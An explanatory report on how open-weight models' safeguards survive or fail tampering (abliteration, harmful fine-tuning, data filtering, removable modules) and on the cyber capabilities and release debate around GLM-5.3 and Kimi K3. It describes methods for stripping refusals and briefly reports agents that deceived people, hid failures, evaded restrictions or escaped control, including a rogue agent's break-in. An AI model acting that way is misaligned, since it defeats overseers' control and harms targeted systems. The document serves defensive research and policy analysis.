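Researchers who propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the evidence, the strongest resistance that outside testers had found lasted several hundred training steps, and most safety training and unlearning failed within dozens of steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still cites the limit of several hundred steps.

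Part of this gap comes from the difference in units, because one step usually processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps cover 4,800 examples, which falls within the range that some developers claim. Comparing a claim measured in examples with a test measured in steps therefore requires knowing the number of examples per step.

The rest probably comes from the choice of attack. Casper and colleagues point out that each defence trains against a narrow class of tampering, and that a model can resist some kinds and fail against others. Outside testers can look for kinds the developer left out. Models whose defences withstood repeated fine-tuning tended to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

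Even much stronger resistance might not stop a determined person. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Simple attacks on the same defences

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested whether an attacker can break a defended model without fine-tuning it. They applied abliteration, which removes refusals by editing the weights directly, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Another language model judged the replies to two sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and AdvBench. The last column gives each model's pre-attack score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

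| Defence | Attack success rate on BeaverTails, before and after abliteration | Attack success rate on AdvBench, before and after | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training only | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 47.4% |

SEAM made almost no difference on AdvBench. TAR helped more, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by about 21 percentage points, on a test where guessing would score 25%.

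The test favored the attacker because it counted a request as a success if any of up to 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer. With a single version chosen in advance, the attack's success rate on BeaverTails was 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR. TAR's advantage did not hold in a later experiment in the same paper, where abliteration succeeded 83% of the time on BeaverTails against the same Llama model with TAR.

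TAR and SEAM are meant to make fine-tuning harder, but abliteration doesn't involve fine-tuning. The edited model can still use the harmful knowledge from its original training. Kuo and colleagues responded by simulating abliteration during training as well. When they combined this with TAR, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 99% for the undefended model, and fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 77%. Despite these reductions, the model is not well protected, because it still answers two thirds of harmful requests after a simple edit.

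### Filtering out biology before training

O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep models from learning knowledge useful in making biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text on certain biology topics and some without it. They tested the models on facts about virology and laboratory methods that are harmless themselves but stand in for the dangerous knowledge.

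The filter has two stages. A simple program first checks each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these words and stayed in the training data. A small classifier then scores the remaining documents and removes those above a threshold. An article on food safety might mention several pathogens and still pass the second stage. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model.

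The strictest version had no second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without having learned the subject. On the original biology test, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a version that never showed the model the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall.

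The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what the circuit-breaking defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the filtered models' biology knowledge. This helps honest companies that customise a model, because they can't accidentally restore knowledge that their training data doesn't contain.

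Computing power is a minor obstacle at this scale. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material would take more expertise. They acknowledge that nobody knows how good the data must be for an attack to work.

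### When the missing facts are in the prompt

A model can use facts in its prompt that it did not learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models performed well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Someone could supply facts in the same way by connecting a filtered model to a search tool, though that person could also read the search results without the model.

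Circuit breaking helped by making the models worse at using biology text in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the facts in the prompt.

Filtering also seems to do little about behaviour that needs no special knowledge. Models trained on data filtered for toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests can arise from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Hacking is difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and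 colleagues list it as an open question.

### A challenge to the Deep Ignorance result

O'Brien and Casper also co-wrote the review that found other defences weak, so tests by other researchers are especially valuable. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the filtered models resisted tampering because of how their weights happened to be arranged.

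Different weights can produce the same outputs, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. Adding 1 to the first number changes the products to 18 and 16. Similarly, the same training step can affect one version of a model more than another. Rosati and colleagues rearranged the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs, then fine-tuned it for 293 steps on biology questions.

| Model | Accuracy on questions used in fine-tuning | Accuracy on other questions |
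|---|---|---|
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rearranged weights | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |

Rearranging the unfiltered model's weights in a different way made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own. They also prove that an artificial model with no information about a task can still learn it in one step, so a lack of information alone can't guarantee slow learning.

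The experiment does not quite support the stronger conclusion. The rearranged model matched the unfiltered one only on questions it was trained on. It scored 6 percentage points lower on the others, although with three runs per model that gap could be due to chance. The test also ran for far fewer steps than the original study's 10,000. But the experiment does show that a developer can't rely on one fine-tuning test with one arrangement of the weights.

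### Finer filters

Removing whole documents throws away harmless text along with the dangerous parts. Rathi and Radford instead hid individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. If a travel article includes a paragraph on treating snakebites, their filter can hide the medical words and keep the rest. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

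Before any tampering, the largest model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing RMU. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found.

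Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. This result runs against the concern that a model may need to know about a subject to recognise and refuse questions on it. But the document-filtered model did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

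In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table covers their largest models, with about 1 billion parameters. The last two columns show how much each model's prediction error differed from the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning.

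| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Change in error on general text | Change in error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| RMU after filtering | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

With suppression, the attack took about 20 times as long as with filtering alone, though suppression also slightly weakened the model's other abilities. The attack still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in the model's original training.

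The table also shows that results depend heavily on the measure used. Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's tests but withstood 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, and a model can probably get much better at this by learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on specific facts, which take longer to learn.

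### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering leaves the developer with a model that is ignorant for everyone, including vaccine researchers. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put the sensitive knowledge in separate modules instead. Each layer computes

output = E_core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

where E_core is the main part of the layer, each of the other E terms is a small module for one subject, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, text on virology always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module.

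A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the full model for vetted users of its hosted service. Deleting the module prevents people who download the model from turning it back on, which they could do if it were only switched off.

Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters. Switching off a module worked about as well as filtering out the same data, and took one training run instead of the five that filtering would have needed. The method also handled unlabelled text better. When only half the training data had labels, models with the modules off did as well on the unwanted subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtered models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a related method is similarly robust to labelling mistakes but needs some extra computation.

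The tampering test used only about 0.5 million tokens of fine-tuning text, and Roland and colleagues expect that more text would partly restore the missing knowledge. They have not tested the effect of adding refusal training afterwards. Subjects that overlap heavily with useful ones may also be impossible to separate from them.

Rathi and Radford, and separately Roland and colleagues, found that filtering had a larger effect in larger models, which is encouraging. But a larger model may also learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses, and Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, is about 145 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

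Some developers of biological models already filter their data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genetic model Evo 2 leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Fine-tuning on such viruses improved some abilities that could be misused.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

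Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would defeat the model's safeguards and tried to measure how dangerous the result would be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the 120-billion-parameter version to stop refusing and to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They had in mind an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

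Refusals were no obstacle. The researchers brought the refusal rate close to zero without reducing the model's other abilities.

In biology, the altered model improved substantially. It was still worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models, on three of four main benchmarks, and beat it by one point on the fourth. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It generally outperformed the other open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but usually by a small margin. OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what open-weight models could already do.

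The cybersecurity training achieved little. The altered model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, where a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss also did not reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* says these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

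The tests supported releasing gpt-oss when similar models were already available. They did not show that its safeguards would survive, and they provide little evidence about stronger models. Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases across a series of releases could add up to a dangerous level. They may also have missed some of the model's abilities, because they did not restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered from the training data.

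Tse and colleagues say worst-case testing with harmful fine-tuning is necessary before any open-weight release. They say the testing should also cover other changes, such as compressing a model or merging it with another.

### Why filtering helped in one study and not the other

OpenAI's paper also includes a less encouraging result for filtering. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it cut several biology datasets by about half. It made no such cut for o4-mini, a hosted model that performs similarly on general tests. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, they did about equally well in biology.

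The likeliest explanation is that half the data was still enough. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer drops each document with a probability of one half, the chance that all ten disappear is

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the subject, and their strictest filter threw out many harmless ones to be safe.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with the same design on the same amount of text, so the filter was the main difference between them. OpenAI, by contrast, compared two separate products that could differ in many other ways. Its biology tests also included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which requires reasoning as well as memory.

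OpenAI separately used a filter from GPT-4o to remove hazardous text from the gpt-oss training data. The comparison with o4-mini was meant to test the halving, so it is not evidence that this filter failed. Casper and colleagues conclude from the two studies that filtering can work but may depend heavily on how developers do it. They add that developers rarely publish how much they removed, which makes it hard to tell which models' training data was filtered thoroughly.

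### What each safeguard survives

The tests behind this table used different models and measures, so the rows do not form an exact ranking.

| Safeguard | What it survives | What defeats it | Cost in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Most single hostile prompts | A few harmful training examples, or abliteration | Some refusals of harmless requests |
| Circuit breaking | Many hostile prompts, and dangerous facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning, even on harmless text | Little in the *Deep Ignorance* tests |
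| Unlearning with RMU | Ordinary questions on the subject | Brief fine-tuning on the subject | Small in general, larger in related subjects |
| SEAM | Direct harmful requests | Abliteration | 5 points on MMLU |
| TAR | Some fine-tuning, and abliteration in some tests | Longer or different fine-tuning, and abliteration in other tests | About 21 points on MMLU |
| Thorough document filtering | 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in one study, and fine-tuning on harmless text | Facts in the prompt, or enough new training text; rearranging the weights may speed this up | No clear loss outside the filtered subject in the largest test |
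| Token filtering | About 13 times as much fine-tuning text as RMU | Facts in the prompt (probably), or more training text | Small, mainly in related subjects |
| Document filtering with suppression | About 20 times as much fine-tuning text as filtering alone | About 2 million tokens of training text in a small model | Small in general, larger in related subjects |
| Deleting a module before release | Small amounts of fine-tuning, about as well as filtering | More training text, and probably facts in the prompt | Small, if the subject can be separated |

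## What harm the missing controls add, and the dispute over open release

Open-weight models can already do a good deal of hacking work, and their safeguards rarely prevent it. There is still little public evidence that they have caused serious harm. The dispute over releasing them is mostly about what would happen if nobody released them.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it adds to what people can already do with hosted models, search engines and existing tools. If H₁ is the expected harm with the release and H₀ is the expected harm without it, then

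marginal risk = H₁ − H₀

Suppose that without a new model, criminals would try to break into small companies 1,000 times a year and succeed 2% of the time, for 20 break-ins. The model makes the work easier, so they try 1,500 times and succeed 3% of the time. That makes 45 break-ins, so the release adds 25, which is its marginal risk. But if defenders use the same model to repair their systems and the success rate falls to 1%, the 1,500 attempts lead to 15 break-ins and the marginal risk is −5. These numbers are invented, and much of the dispute is about which case is closer to the truth.

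Nobody can observe H₀ once a model is released, so the answer depends on what people assume about the alternatives. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs as the most advanced models without using them. A skilled team therefore gains less from an open model than a beginner does.

A hosted model counts toward H₀ only in the form that a criminal can use. A capable model with strong filters is of little use to a criminal, but one with weak filters may be almost as useful as a downloaded model. FAR.AI estimates that Grok 4.5's hacking safeguards cost $24 to defeat. This lowers the estimated marginal risk of open models, but only because it raises the estimate of the risk that already exists.

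The added harm also depends on timing. If a rival would have published an equally capable model three months later, the release adds only three months of harm, or about 6 break-ins at the rate of 25 a year. But every developer can make this argument. OpenAI's researchers warned when they tested gpt-oss that if each developer compares its model only with the last open release, a series of small steps can add up to a large change.

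### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models released earlier. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with no security training and some for a specialist with ten years' experience. AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps.

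| Tested by | Open-weight model | Test | Months behind comparable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity assessment, September 2026 | About 4 |

AISI summarises its 2026 results as a gap of 4 to 7 months. That summary leaves out a result from the simulated network, where DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer network tests.

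In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI cautioned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would match them. CAISI's September figure for GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one open model has come close, after roughly the usual delay.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders. Companies and agencies that can use the strongest closed models have a few months to fix the flaws those models find before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

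Open models were also cheaper in these tests. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress, but someone could run it about 70 times for the cost of one run with Opus.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on its hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

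| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks where the model could run any code it liked | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

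ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Models earn credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever gaining full control.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes switched off the American models' surrounding safeguards to test their full abilities, so the last column shows abilities that a stranger normally could not get from the public versions. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2, which is a more useful comparison for marginal risk because anyone could already download GLM-5.2.

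The institutes estimate that the one complete attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and they conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it initial access. With one success in ten runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10%, an attacker who ran the model ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

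On a real network, the failed runs might expose the attacker. The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure that a route to the end existed. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model could break into a well-defended bank, though it is more relevant to targets like a dental practice that hasn't updated its server in years.

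### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it wanted two weeks to test and strengthen the controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners had access.

Baptista and Chen wrote in their Reuters report on the launch that, in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at confirming security flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark. It scored much lower at turning flaws into attacks, with 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench. Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations.

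Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, the documentation published with the weights, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Axios reports that the company had the model practise cybersecurity tasks to get better at finding flaws, so the improvement can't have been a complete surprise. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a developer can apparently more than double a model's scores on attack benchmarks without building a new base model.

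Z.ai added three layers of protection. It screened requests to its hosted service, checked the purpose of a task while the model was reasoning, and trained the model to refuse. The Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times) recalls in *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* that Z.ai said openly at the launch that only the refusal training would still work after the weights were public.

The company also said it would restrict the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users, a limit it can reliably enforce only on its own service.

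The weights came out on 25 August, three days before Z.ai's own deadline according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The delay had lasted 11 days.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, rated the model's attack-code ability at more than twice its predecessor's, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That agrees with Z.ai's own claim.

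The sharpest criticism came from Anthropic on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards in place.

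Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted in April. GLM-5.3 completed a full attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to help find a previously unknown browser flaw, and confirmed in an isolated environment that an attack exploiting the flaw worked.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It ran the tests on both companies' models, and the comparison favours the hosted models it sells in competition with Z.ai's cheaper ones. A Claude model with safeguards has filters as well as refusal training, so the zero result shows what a filter can add against simple attacks. It doesn't show that Claude would resist any better if someone had its weights.

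Other testers support parts of the criticism, but none of them has repeated Anthropic's 64% to 100% measurement. CAISI and the Japanese institute confirm that the model is capable. The security firm Irregular tested the officially released weights and found almost no refusals. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's October evaluation, which used 13 multi-stage attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data.

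Closed models remained well ahead. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, though the two sets of tests were not identical.

Irregular also found a reason to be careful with all the scores for finding flaws. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered from training, so it could sometimes spot a planted change by comparing the two versions. It repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the testers explicitly prohibited this. CyberGym uses known flaws in real software, so memory may also have raised Z.ai's score of 84.5%. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the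 rankings may be more reliable than the percentages.

Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings. At the launch, it said that only refusal training would remain after release, which is the closest it has come to answering Anthropic. With that statement, Z.ai conceded most of the point about missing controls, but not that releasing the model was a mistake.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

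All of these tests show what someone could do. Confirmed cases of people doing it with open-weight models are much rarer.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug. The malware sent written instructions to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder and ran the commands it got back, which gathered information and documents from infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The model probably added little harm, because any competent programmer could have written those commands in advance. The malware also reached Qwen through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the attackers gave up the privacy of running a downloaded copy.

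Some of the best-documented AI-assisted attacks used a hosted model. Anthropic has published accounts of a criminal who used Claude to steal data and extort victims, and of an espionage campaign that relied on Claude for much of the work. Anthropic could investigate because the requests had passed through its servers. If the attackers had run a private copy of GLM-5.2, no provider would have had a record of the requests, so comparing the number of published cases would make open models look safer than they are.

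Forum posts are weaker evidence. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* cites Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, who said that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be turned to hacking soon after its release in June 2026. Such posts show interest, and perhaps some experiments, but people on criminal forums also boast. Baker also said that much of the AI-made malware researchers had seen in real use was not very good, and he thinks most criminals still lack the skill to expand their operations greatly with AI. The claims NPR collected from users of altered models are also weak evidence, since few can be checked.

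By 6 October, six weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, no one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, relays this observation from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models.

It does weaken the case a little. Suppose each serious attack that used the model had a 10% chance of being traced to it in public. If there had been ten such attacks, the chance that none was traced would be

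(1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 35%

With 50 attacks, the chance of seeing no reports would be only about 0.5%. The lack of reports is therefore evidence against a large wave of attacks, but very weak evidence against a few. Six weeks is also a short time, since investigators can take months to discover a break-in, and they may never learn which tools the intruder used. The 10% figure is a guess, and the real one could be much lower for private copies.

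### The case against releasing the strongest models

Because developers can't recall published weights, AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities. This matters even if misuse isn't common today, because a model that seems harmless at release may become dangerous months later, when someone publishes better software for running it as an agent.

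Without monitoring, it is harder to notice when that happens. An attacker with a private copy can train it for a specific target and "operate with zero visibility to any provider or defender", as Travis Lanham, a founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* makes this its main argument. Cybercrime is a chain of different jobs, and no single job is the main constraint. A private agent that helps with all of them could therefore change the whole business more than a more capable model that criminals can't use.

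By this argument, a model can be behind the frontier and still add a lot of risk. Kimi K3 is much worse at hacking than the best American models, but use of those models is monitored for misuse, and use of Kimi K3 on a private server isn't.

Open release also gives defenders less time to fix flaws. With restricted access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Someone then has to write a repair for each flaw and every user has to install it, while an attacker needs only one system without the repair. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with near-frontier hacking skills three days after GLM-5.3's announcement. He too leads a company that sells hosted models, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it.

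### The case for open release

Defenders also need strong models, and the companies that control hosted models can't identify every defender in advance. Z.ai argues that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools without having to apply to a few closed-model providers. It reported using GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 real projects, and rated 1,097 of them as medium or high severity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that some were about 40 years old. Z.ai said that 100 security companies had built its models into their products or work by mid-September.

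The best example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where GLM-5.2 did the analysis that hosted models had refused to do. According to Reuters, the intruder was a rogue agent from OpenAI, which keeps its own strongest models closed. Reuters has also identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, though agents at American companies had.

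Hosted safeguards also fail in more ordinary ways. The cheap attacks on Grok 4.5 show how weak a provider's protection can be, and *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a minority of automated attacks succeed even against well-protected Claude models. Supporters of open release can reasonably ask why an open-weight model should have to meet a standard that some hosted services don't.

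Much of the benefit of open weights lies outside cybersecurity. A hospital can run a model in its own building and keep patient records there. A company can build a product on a model that no provider will change or retire, whereas users of a hosted model depend on its owner. For instance, Anthropic had to redeploy Claude Fable 5 before everyone could use it again. Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside, and AISI says that some of its safety research depends on them. Researchers used open-weight models to discover that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, and to do most of the work on making safeguards last.

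The political argument is about who controls access to the strongest models. If only a few companies hold them, those companies choose which hospitals, newspapers and governments to trust with access, and they can change their minds. Publishing the weights takes that choice away from the companies and from everyone else, including an elected government that might have wanted to restrict a particular model.

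A writer at Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on strengthening their own and companies' systems. The defensive advice is good whatever one thinks of open release. But restrictions can be worth having even if they only delay the spread of a capability, since a few months' delay gives governments and companies the time they need to strengthen those systems.

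Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, and Z.ai acknowledged the danger when it held back the weights. Their main factual disagreement is whether defenders or attackers gain more from the same model. Large companies with good security staff probably gain from a tool that finds their flaws. A small business that never installs updates gains nothing from the repairs, but its attackers still get the tool. Open release could therefore lower the risk for the first group and raise it for the second, and an average for the whole economy would hide the difference.

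The case for open release is strong for older and weaker models, because similar models are already public and withholding another would achieve little. It is weakest for a model that is clearly better at attacks than any model already available for download, as GLM-5.3 seems to have been in August 2026.

### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with selected partners or a monitored service and publishing the weights later. None of the ten developers that Casper and colleagues surveyed described doing this for safety reasons. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly cite safety as the reason for a delay, and he took this as a sign that practice was improving. The delay was a real change, but Wagner is not a disinterested judge, because Concordia has worked with Z.ai on a safety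 framework.

It was also very short. Suppose defenders install half of the needed repairs every 60 days. After t days, the repaired share is

1 − (1/2)^(t ÷ 60)

which is 12% after 11 days and 75% after 120. The 60 days are invented, and some urgent repairs go out much faster. But a delay as long as the gap that AISI measured would clearly help defenders more than the one Z.ai chose. It would cost Z.ai more as well, since a rival might publish first and take the customers.

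Early access for defenders does little for people outside the chosen group. Z.ai promised to add partners gradually and to audit selected open-source projects, which would help some of those people. But a partner can only repair its own software, and the companies that use that software still have to install the new version.

A delay before release can also allow time for outside testing. The 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the promised release of its weights gave two governments a chance to test the model and publish their results first. Those results could have led Moonshot to change the model or postpone the release, but nothing required it to do either. A fixed delay ends regardless of what the tests find, so in a serious staged release, the developer must decide beforehand what result would keep the weights private.

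OpenAI and Anthropic permanently restricted their most capable hacking models, which organisations must register to use. The companies can therefore close an account later, but the restriction excludes many honest users. A developer that stages a release before opening the weights can cut off users only until the weights are available to download. The value of a staged release depends on how much the developer and the defenders get done before then, and 11 days was too little time for most of the work.
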